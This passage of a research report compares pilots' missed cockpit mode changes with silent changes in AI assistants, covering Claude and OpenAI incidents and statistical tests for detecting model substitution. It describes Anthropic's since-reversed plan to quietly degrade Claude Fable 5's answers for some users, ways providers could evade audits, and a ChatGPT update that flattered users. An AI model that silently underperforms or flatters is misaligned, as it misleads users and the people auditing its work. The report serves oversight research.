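The vibration also sped up responses. For one event, pilots who felt it responded in about two seconds, compared with five seconds for pilots who had only the visual display. For most other events, they responded about one second faster. The advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reports that detection by touch stayed near perfect even then, and that the vibrations did not disturb the pilots' other tasks. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while using the arm that received it, and vibration from the aircraft might mask the signal.

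Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested two signals at the edge of the visual field: a more noticeable version of the existing annunciation and a strip of light across the bottom of both screens. With either signal, pilots detected more mode changes and responded faster than with the existing display. But Sarter reports that they still missed many changes, and that in a follow-up experiment detection fell when the cue appeared among moving objects of a similar colour, as it would on most modern flight decks.

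Some visual designs attract attention better than others. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five kinds of alert on a controller's screen and found movement more effective than colour, even animated colour. Controllers missed no alerts with three of the designs, but two of those were intrusive. Another approach is to mark the mode change on data the pilot already watches. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2019) tested a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading reading that the new mode affected. The 20 participants' reported mental demand and eye movements differed between the new display and the old one, but these measures are less direct evidence than a count of detected changes.

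Operators can notice a cue without understanding what it means. In the tactile study, the position of the vibration on the wrist told pilots which of two kinds of change had occurred. They misread 7 of 168 cues. With peripheral cues that differed in colour, they misread 1 of 576. Sarter considers this encouraging, but describes the information as very limited. Telling two signals apart is far easier than working out what VNAV ALT will do at the descent point. A vibration would probably have helped the seven 747 pilots who seem not to have looked, but it would have done little to help anyone who read the annunciation and did not know what it meant.

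### What small samples and simulators leave uncertain

Percentages based on 20 participants are imprecise. If 4 of 20 pilots set the right mode, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 8% to 42%. The tactile study had seven people in each group. Its participants averaged a little over 600 flight hours, compared with about 8,500 for the experienced pilots in the Sarter and Woods study, so airline crews might respond differently to the same cues.

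Simulators can bias the results in either direction. In one hour, researchers present several events that a pilot might rarely meet in service, and participants who know they are being studied may be more alert than usual. The cue experiments also made detecting uncommanded changes part of the pilots' task. Since expectation strongly affects detection, the 83% detection rate for visual cues is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary flight, where a pilot may go months without such a change. However, participants in both 20-pilot studies flew beside an experimenter or instructor rather than a colleague who might have caught their errors. The overlap Jarvis found suggests a colleague would have caught only some of them.

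The wrist cue also had the advantage of being the only signal the pilots received by touch. If designers added other touch signals, pilots would have to tell them apart, and some of the benefit could disappear.

These doubts are mostly about the rates. Experiments on different aircraft, using different methods, have consistently found that competent pilots miss displayed modes and misunderstand some of the ones they see.

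### Findings to test AI methods against

Pilots train on a system with a fixed list of named modes. Most people who oversee an AI assistant have no such training or list, so miss rates from cockpits do not apply to them. They may well miss mode changes for the same reasons as pilots, though, and those reasons suggest five tests for any method of detecting silent shifts.

1. **Operators watch the process more than the mode indicator.** A warning that appears away from the answer or the code an overseer is reading may go unread.
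2. **Operators miss changes they did not command.** A method that depends on the overseer deciding to check will work worst when a provider, a router or the model itself causes the change.
3. **Looking at an indicator is not understanding it.** A model name or a confidence score is useful only if the overseer knows what it implies for the task at hand.
4. **A cue in an unoccupied sense is noticed more often than another item on a crowded display.** For an assistant that works in text, one more line of text is the weakest place to put a warning.
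5. **A check fed by the same source as the thing checked cannot reveal its failure.** This finding comes from the position-fix alarm on the *Royal Majesty*, and it applies to any method that asks a model to report on itself.

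## Which silent changes have been documented in deployed AI assistants?

Researchers who change a mode in a flight simulator know what they changed and when, but nobody has such a record for AI assistants in everyday use. The closest substitute is the account a provider publishes after users complain, sometimes supplemented by logs that users collected themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have published several of these accounts since 2025.

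### Claude's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the complaints it always receives. By late August, the reports had become frequent enough for the company to investigate, and it found three overlapping faults. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), all three were in the infrastructure that runs the models.

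The first fault began on 5 August, when the service started sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for a coming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share of misrouted requests began to climb, reaching 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

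Those percentages are shares of requests, and the share of users affected was higher. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so after one message went to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually did too. As a result, some users could have repeated problems while others using the same model noticed none. On Google's cloud service, the fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests to Claude.

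On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some answers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English sentences and obvious syntax errors in code. This was the easiest of the three faults to spot, since a user could recognise it from a single answer.

A sampling fault appeared at about the same time. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely next tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but it sometimes dropped the most likely one. Whether this happened depended partly on how many requests the chips were processing together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround that engineers had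 added for a related problem in December 2024 had been hiding the fault. They removed the workaround on 26 August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic found some of these faults quickly. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an early admission by the company that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, until engineers reversed an upgrade. The routing fault took much longer to fix. Anthropic deployed the first fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and finished the work on 18 September. In its status notice of 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some users had meanwhile begun to suspect a deliberate cut in quality. Anthropic denies that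 it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the finished task records a success. Scores also varied from run to run even when nothing had changed. If all of the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had failed outright, an average score would have dropped by less than one point. Anthropic was also not running quality tests continuously on the live service, where the routing fault was.

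Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often could not examine the bad answers. They had no good way to match complaints with recent changes. When negative reports surged on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, nobody immediately connected the two.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and more testing on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the developer Mike Hearn, who thought this response overlooked a simpler problem, that the company seemed to have no unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) for the part that failed. His objection fits the sampling fault well, because the correct output is known exactly in that case. But a unit test could also have missed a fault that came and went with the number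 of requests.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

Six months later, Claude Code users complained again. This time the problems were in the harness and its settings, and programmers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that the company had made deliberately, without expecting them to do much harm.

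On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the program, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The company then added a notice at startup and a more prominent effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April it restored the higher default.

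Anthropic does not explain why most users stayed on "medium". Some may have preferred the speed, while others may have ignored the notices or read them without knowing how much worse the results would be on their own work. A pilot may similarly read VNAV ALT without knowing that the aircraft will not descend. The episode suggests that a clearer label may not solve the problem, since this one named the setting and users could change it with a few keystrokes.

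The change of 26 March contained a real programming error. It worked as follows.

1. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history and sends it back with each new request, so the model can see why it made its earlier edits.
2. The service stores the processed history in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After a period of inactivity it deletes the stored copy.
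3. A user who returned after more than an hour would therefore have to pay for processing the whole history again. Engineers wanted to reduce that cost by removing old reasoning once, at the moment of return, and keeping all new reasoning from then on.
4. The code went on removing it. For the rest of the session, each request kept only the latest block of reasoning and discarded everything before it.
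5. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, the software counted this as a new turn, and the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current step.

The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The shortened history also no longer matched the cached copy, so the service had to reprocess it every time. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast.

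Reviews by people and software, several kinds of automatic test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff all failed to catch the error. An internal experiment interfered, and a separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the error in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The explanation in InfoQ (2026), that staff were using different versions of the program from the public, is therefore only partial. The error also appeared only after an idle hour, so short tests could not catch it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the change that introduced the error.

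On 16 April, the day Opus 4.7 was released, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in performance. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time to measure its effect, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limit on 20 April. Because the limit and Opus 4.7 were introduced on the same day, people who moved to the new model had no earlier experience of it for comparison.

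The changes affected different groups of users on different schedules, and together looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had been investigating since early March without reproducing the problem. According to the blog cozypet, customer support told users that the model had not changed, and one customer, Stella Laurenzo of AMD, published an audit of 6,852 of her own sessions. The support reply may well have been true of the model's weights, but the users' problem was in the harness.

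### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a deliberate silent shift. In the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, Anthropic said it would make the model less effective, without telling the user, on requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the passage, which lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, and retraining a small set of weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

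Anthropic set the limits because recent models can speed up AI development, and it did not want to help those most willing to break its terms against building competing models. It gave its reason for hiding them only after the protests began, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a refused request until a version gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

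Critics replied that a tool should either do what it is asked or tell the user it won't. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought "secret sabotage" gave new support to the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects include some AI development.

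Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the limits themselves because Anthropic would still use its best model for the work it was restricting for others, so making the limits visible does not address his objection.

Anthropic's argument for secrecy has some force, but it doesn't account for two of the company's own incidents, in which users' reports exposed faults that internal tests had missed. If a hidden safeguard flagged an innocent request, the user would see a mediocre answer and have little reason to report it, so errors in the safeguard would be the hardest to find. Hiding the safeguard also gives less protection against a determined developer, who can run the code or put the same question to another company's model. Any researcher in the field who got a poor answer from Fable 5 had to wonder whether it was deliberate.

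Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release. Flagged requests would now go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, a drawback consistent with its original argument. The limits themselves stayed in force. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their request is downgraded* that the company also defended the limits on national security grounds.

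### Automatic routing at OpenAI

A router can fail by sending requests to the wrong model, and it can also work as intended while users think they are talking to another model. OpenAI had both problems within two months. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically among variants of the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* lists four variants and an optional "thinking" mode for harder requests. The autoswitcher, which was part of this system, broke for much of one day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

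Altman did not say how many people were affected. Few users at the time knew how GPT-5 normally behaved, so many could have mistaken the weaker answers for its normal performance. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

The safety router that OpenAI tested in September worked as intended. On 2 September the company had announced that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to models better suited to them. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a user called lex-au, dates the public discovery to 27 September, when someone posted technical data showing that ChatGPT was passing messages to a model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley of OpenAI confirmed the test a day later. Willison quotes him as saying that the router could act on any "sensitive and emotional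 topics", which The Decoder points out was broader than the distress OpenAI had announced. Paying users who had chosen a particular model were angry, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* notes that they could not turn the routing off.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that automatic monitors for suspicious hacking activity might affect some developers using the company's new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but did not mention that an older model might answer instead. On 12 February 2026, a subscriber reported in *Ask HN* (2026) that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become slower and felt different since that morning. The subscriber had switched on detailed logging, which listed the model as GPT-5.2, and asked whether others had seen the same. OpenAI's help text, which a user quotes in the forum thread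 *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, said that the company planned to add notifications of such rerouting. More recent OpenAI guidance describes messages that notify users when a request needs extra safety checks and offer a faster, less capable model as an alternative.

### Codex complaints without a single cause

A rise in complaints does not always lead to a clear fault. After OpenAI released a new Codex model on 15 September 2025, a growing number of users said the agent was getting worse, but the team's own use and main product statistics showed no problem. OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate for a week, moved its staff onto the same setup as customers, and improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports the results.

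The engineers found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so they removed it. A sampling error made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a file edit failed, the agent sometimes deleted and recreated the file, which is dangerous if something interrupts the process.

Users were also connecting more outside tools to Codex, and more sessions were relying on compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each compaction. Some of the apparent degradation may therefore have come from people pushing the agent beyond what it could do well.

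The investigation also missed a separate fault, which the developer John Zachary Fitch described in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. He traced it to a version released on 1 October 2025, which was already in use when the engineers published their findings. A security measure changed some of the settings passed to programs that Codex started, so those programs did not run as they would have for the user. Fitch writes that the fault produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in the released version, on computers with certain setups. He reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after release.

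OpenAI has explained other incidents in much less detail. In May 2026 it said it had fixed two issues behind about 48 hours of weaker performance by GPT-5.5 in Codex, but it never identified them, according to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*.

### Accidents, choices and who found them

| Change | Intended? | What users were told at the time | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude infrastructure faults, 2025 | No | Nothing | User complaints, then an investigation |
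| Lower default effort, 2026 | Yes | A dialog, later more notices | Users felt the effect |
| Discarded reasoning, 2026 | No | Nothing | User complaints, then an investigation |
| Length limit, 2026 | Yes, but not the loss of quality | No specific warning of a loss | Anthropic's broader tests, after complaints |
| Fable 5 limits, 2026 | Yes | A passage in the system card, nothing in the conversation | Readers of the system card |
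| GPT-5 autoswitcher, 2025 | No | An explanation the next day | OpenAI's statement, amid complaints |
| ChatGPT safety router, 2025 | Yes | An earlier post about acute distress | A user's technical data |
| Codex rerouting, 2026 | Yes | A general warning about monitors | A user's log |

Users noticed most of these changes before the provider explained them, but that was rarely enough to establish what had changed. A complaint about quality could stay unresolved for weeks, while a log of the model name settled the matter in one afternoon. A log helps only if it records what changed. For the session that kept losing its reasoning, it would have shown the right model name throughout.

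Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems because they did not pass through the faulty router or ended before a session had been idle for an hour. The position alarm on the ship *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, failed because it depended too heavily on the receiver it was checking.

People inside a company can give an earlier warning, but it helps only if the company acts on it. Before OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI went ahead because the evaluations and trials with a small number of users looked good. Willison (2025) considers this decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

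### The changes nobody noticed

Somebody noticed or disclosed each change described here, and in nearly every case the provider then confirmed it. Changes that nobody noticed or disclosed are missing, as are most that providers never confirmed, so these cases cannot show how often silent shifts occur or what proportion of them users catch. They also cannot show that accidents are more common than deliberate changes, because a provider has more reason to explain an embarrassing fault than to reveal a restriction nobody has found.

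Complaints are also a poor measure. Willison, writing about the Opus 4.1 fault, says that complaints of declining quality often turn out to be unfounded, but nobody has published a count of how many were. Most figures for how many requests a fault affected come from the company responsible, and outsiders cannot see the data behind them.

The faults that were discovered also tended to leave a conspicuous trace. On 28 April 2026 an engineer at Google noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. OpenAI traced the habit to errors in training. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found it had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. A slight tendency to skip a check or prefer a weaker method could persist through just as many versions, with no out-of-place word to search for.

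## Can users or auditors detect that an AI service has changed?

A user who suspects that an assistant has got worse can ask it the same questions every week and compare the scores. But a language model picks its words partly at random, so the scores vary even when the service has not changed. The user therefore needs many questions to show that a small decline is real.

### How many questions it takes

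Suppose an assistant normally answers 80% of test questions correctly and then falls to 77%. To detect the fall, an auditor needs about *n* questions in each period, where

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an unchanged service causes a false alarm in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test catches a real fall of this size four times out of five. With rates of 80% and 77%, *n* is about 2,900.

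A fault that affects few requests is much harder to find. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Claude's routing fault did at first, and lowered their scores by 20 points, the average would fall by only 0.16 points (0.008 × 20). The formula divides by the square of the difference, so the auditor would need about a million questions in each period.

Repeating the same questions in both periods reduces the number of questions needed, because the auditor can ignore every question whose result stayed the same. If 6.5% of the questions go from right to wrong and 3.5% go from wrong to right, about 870 questions are enough to detect the net loss of 3 points. This advantage depends on how stable the answers are. If a question's first result did not help to predict its second, about 34% of the results would change and the advantage would disappear. Even with only 10% changing, detecting a loss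 of 0.16 points would take some 300,000 questions.

A cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, saves time in a different way. The auditor keeps a running total instead of waiting for the end of a period. To detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%, the auditor adds log(0.23/0.20), about 0.14, for each wrong answer and subtracts log(0.80/0.77), about 0.04, for each right one, but never lets the total go below zero. The total keeps falling back towards zero while accuracy is 80%, but at 77% it tends to climb until it crosses a threshold and sets off the alarm.

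*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses an alarm of this kind to monitor companies that host AI models, with a threshold of log(100), about 4.6. At that threshold, a fall to 77% in the example would set off the alarm after roughly 1,400 questions on average, and a fall to 60% after about 140. An unchanged service would cause a false alarm about once every 40,000 questions. The delay is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so a fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

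These figures apply only if the auditor knows the normal success rate and each answer is independent of the others. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that answers in real use are often not independent, because one exchange depends on the last. Even so, an automatic alarm has an important advantage over a user's vigilance because it runs whether or not anyone expects a change. Pilots tend to miss changes they did not command because they have no reason to look for them.

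### Comparing the answers themselves

Marking an answer right or wrong discards most of the information in it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares whole answers instead. The test checks whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model with the same settings. One set comes from the service and the other from a reference, such as a copy of the model that the auditor runs or the same service at an earlier date.

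The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If nothing has changed, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and the result is close to zero. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times, recalculating the result each time, to find out how far from zero it can get by chance.

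With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save money, and watermarking hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization, to 16 bits. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints, which are companies' services for particular models, for four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the endpoints produced different answers from the weights Meta had released.

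Meta publishes the Llama weights, so the reference in that study did not depend on the companies under test. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* lacked an independent reference because it compared two estimates from the same instruments. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can run a private copy of Claude or GPT-5, so users of those models can only compare the official service with its own past, or a reseller with the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared a reseller's "GPT-5" with the official one and found that they differed statistically on two benchmarks. A match would have been weaker evidence, because it would have covered only the prompts in the test.

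An official service can also change while an auditor is using it as a reference. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tested three models on four dates about two weeks apart and found that the gap between their effort levels varied, mostly because the low setting changed. An auditor who relied on an old reference might therefore accuse an honest reseller. The paper's method avoids stored references by comparing two sets of requests made on the same day, so a change in the official service affects both equally.

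### When a provider mixes models

A provider that wants to save money without being caught can send only some requests to a cheaper model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this against the test by Gao and colleagues. When 20% of the answers came from a quantized model, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, its power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version, well below the median in the original study.

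Other simple checks did worse. When software trained to recognise a model by its style tried to tell quantized versions from originals, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself also failed, because a hidden instruction could make it claim to be Llama, and few models could state their own size or precision correctly. A provider can also defeat fixed benchmark questions by recognising them and sending only those to the advertised model.

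*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that is harder to recognise. The auditor sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once and generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the model. The test scores every answer by how high its tokens rank among the local model's predictions, then finds where the service's answer to each prompt falls among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, that position is equally likely to fall anywhere from bottom to top. The standard Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the positions are spread evenly.

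The rank test's power against 4-bit quantization, averaged over every proportion of substituted answers from none to all, was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models. The test by Gao and colleagues scored between 0.21 and 0.63 with the same number of requests. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit quantization. The rank test was better at finding hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safety limits, with an average power of about 0.86 or higher.

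Both tests are less reliable when honest providers use different settings. A provider may add its own instructions or change the temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most likely token. *API-TAIL* (2026), by a team at TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated the two tests to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, neither recalibrated test detected a provider that substituted 10% of its answers.

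Its own three-step method assumes that a change of settings affects all answers, while a substitute model produces a few odd ones.

1. A local copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each token in an answer is, compared with what the model would expect on average. Adding these differences and dividing by their standard deviation gives the answer a score, *z*.
2. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores for the whole batch average about zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings.
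3. The auditor counts the answers with *z* above 3. The service fails if there are more of them than honest settings normally produce.

On 26 apparently honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But in one setting, where an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform replaced a newer one, it never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. No experiment used a substitution rate below 5%. At the Claude routing fault's rate of 0.8%, about a fifth of 200-request audits would include no affected answers.

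*AgentProv* (2026) proposes comparing agents by their tool choices instead of their wording, because a provider's added instructions may change an agent's wording without changing which tool it prefers. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job and records how often it picks each one. The auditor then repeats the test on a reference model and measures the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies.

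Cai and colleagues see the most robust solution as a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3% under heavy load. But the provider has to agree to install it, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A certificate for the weights also would not cover a harness running elsewhere.

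### Monitoring every hour

Continuous monitoring has to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The paper instead proposes sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply.

Some services also return the log probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes several users' requests together. The auditor therefore averages each token's value over several requests, repeats this at a later date, and calculates the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. The auditor can again shuffle the requests between the two dates to see how large a difference chance could produce.

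The table gives the results for 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. The score is the probability that a method rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
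| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Testing a service every hour at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 438 false alarms a year even if the service never changed. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months, they therefore counted a change only if the test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details and two did not reply, so the true number of changes is unknown.

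*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned these probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change to its weights usually makes no visible difference. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the answer alternates between them. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie. In their theory, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio approaches zero for an ordinary prompt but grows without limit for a border input.

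An auditor finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping the ones whose answers differ. Three answers to an unchanged border input will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the method combines five such prompts. It scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models and cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to run at zero temperature, scored 0.88 and cost $67.

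Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers, Gao and colleagues | Several answers per prompt and a reference | Mixing in a small share of substitutes |
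| Rank test, Zhu and colleagues | One answer per prompt and a local copy of the model | Mild quantization, or a wide range of honest settings |
| Odd answers, *API-TAIL* | One answer per prompt and a local copy of the model | A substitute that closely resembles the original |
| Log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues | Log probabilities and an earlier sample | Withholding them, or a change that spares the first token |
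| Border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues | Near-tied prompts and an earlier sample | Hiding the start of the model's output |

### A change is not always a loss

A test sensitive enough to detect one step of extra training will also detect harmless changes. Zhu and colleagues found that one service always left out the space at the start of an answer, which caused the similarity test to flag it in every trial. When they restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials. Gao and colleagues compared their statistic with accuracy on a programming benchmark and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39).

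A well-known dispute in 2023 was about whether a change in a model's output showed a loss of ability. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered had dropped from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The marks made the code easier to display but stopped it from running when the test software submitted the whole answer. The study had measured a change in format, so its figure could not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

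The dispute was about what the change meant. It would have broken company software that ran GPT-4's answers directly, but someone copying code from a chat window might have preferred the new format. The versions also had different names, so this was not an unannounced change to a fixed version.

An overseer who gets an alarm from any of the statistical tests may know that a service has changed but not whether the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one. A scored set of the user's own tasks would be a good second test, since it measures the loss the user cares about.

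### An audit of one customer's logs

The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 did not affect Anthropic's API, so tests of the API would have missed them. Stella Laurenzo instead audited what the agent had done in 6,852 sessions, which included 234,760 tool calls, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. She found that Claude had moved from reading code before changing it to editing first.

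| Period in 2026 | Files read for each edit |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 |

Over roughly the same time, the share of prompts showing frustration rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards.

InfoQ considers her findings a close match for the three causes that Anthropic later identified, though it notes that Anthropic's account does not verify every claim. The symptoms fit, but the dates fit less well. Only the lower default effort, introduced on 4 March, falls within the periods she studied. It could help explain the decline from 2.8 to 2.0, since effort affects how many files the model reads. But most of the overall decline came in the middle period, and only the last four days of that period followed the change. The fault that discarded reasoning began on 26 March, after her last period ended, and the limit on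 answer length came in April.

An earlier change may account for some of the gap. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, wrote that adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, had become the default on 9 February with the release of Opus 4.6. In another reply, Cherny examined five conversations from a different user and found no reasoning on the turns where the model had invented facts. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking had allotted too little reasoning to those turns. Anthropic did not include this among its three causes.

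Cherny also disputed Laurenzo's finding that Claude was reasoning less. Claude Code could leave reasoning out of the stored logs even when the model produced it, so the logs might understate how much the model reasoned. That objection does not affect her count of reads and edits, which are logged as separate actions.

The count is also weak evidence because the work differed between periods. The same agent may need fewer reads per edit when a programmer is finishing a project in March than when they were exploring it, still unfamiliar, in January. Anthropic's findings make it likely that part of the March decline was real, but they do not explain the larger fall in February. Rerunning a fixed set of her tasks each week would have helped separate a change in Claude Code from a change in her own work.

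## Does a language model's uncertainty rise when it is out of its depth?

Repeated tests can show that a service has changed, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. To assess single answers, researchers have developed uncertainty signals, which are scores that should be higher when an answer is likely to be false. If such a score rose whenever a system degraded, changed its strategy or left its competence envelope, it could serve as a mode annunciation, and overseers could use it without a reference copy of the model or a list of correct answers. Most experiments have tested only whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones while the system stays the same.

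### How to measure uncertainty

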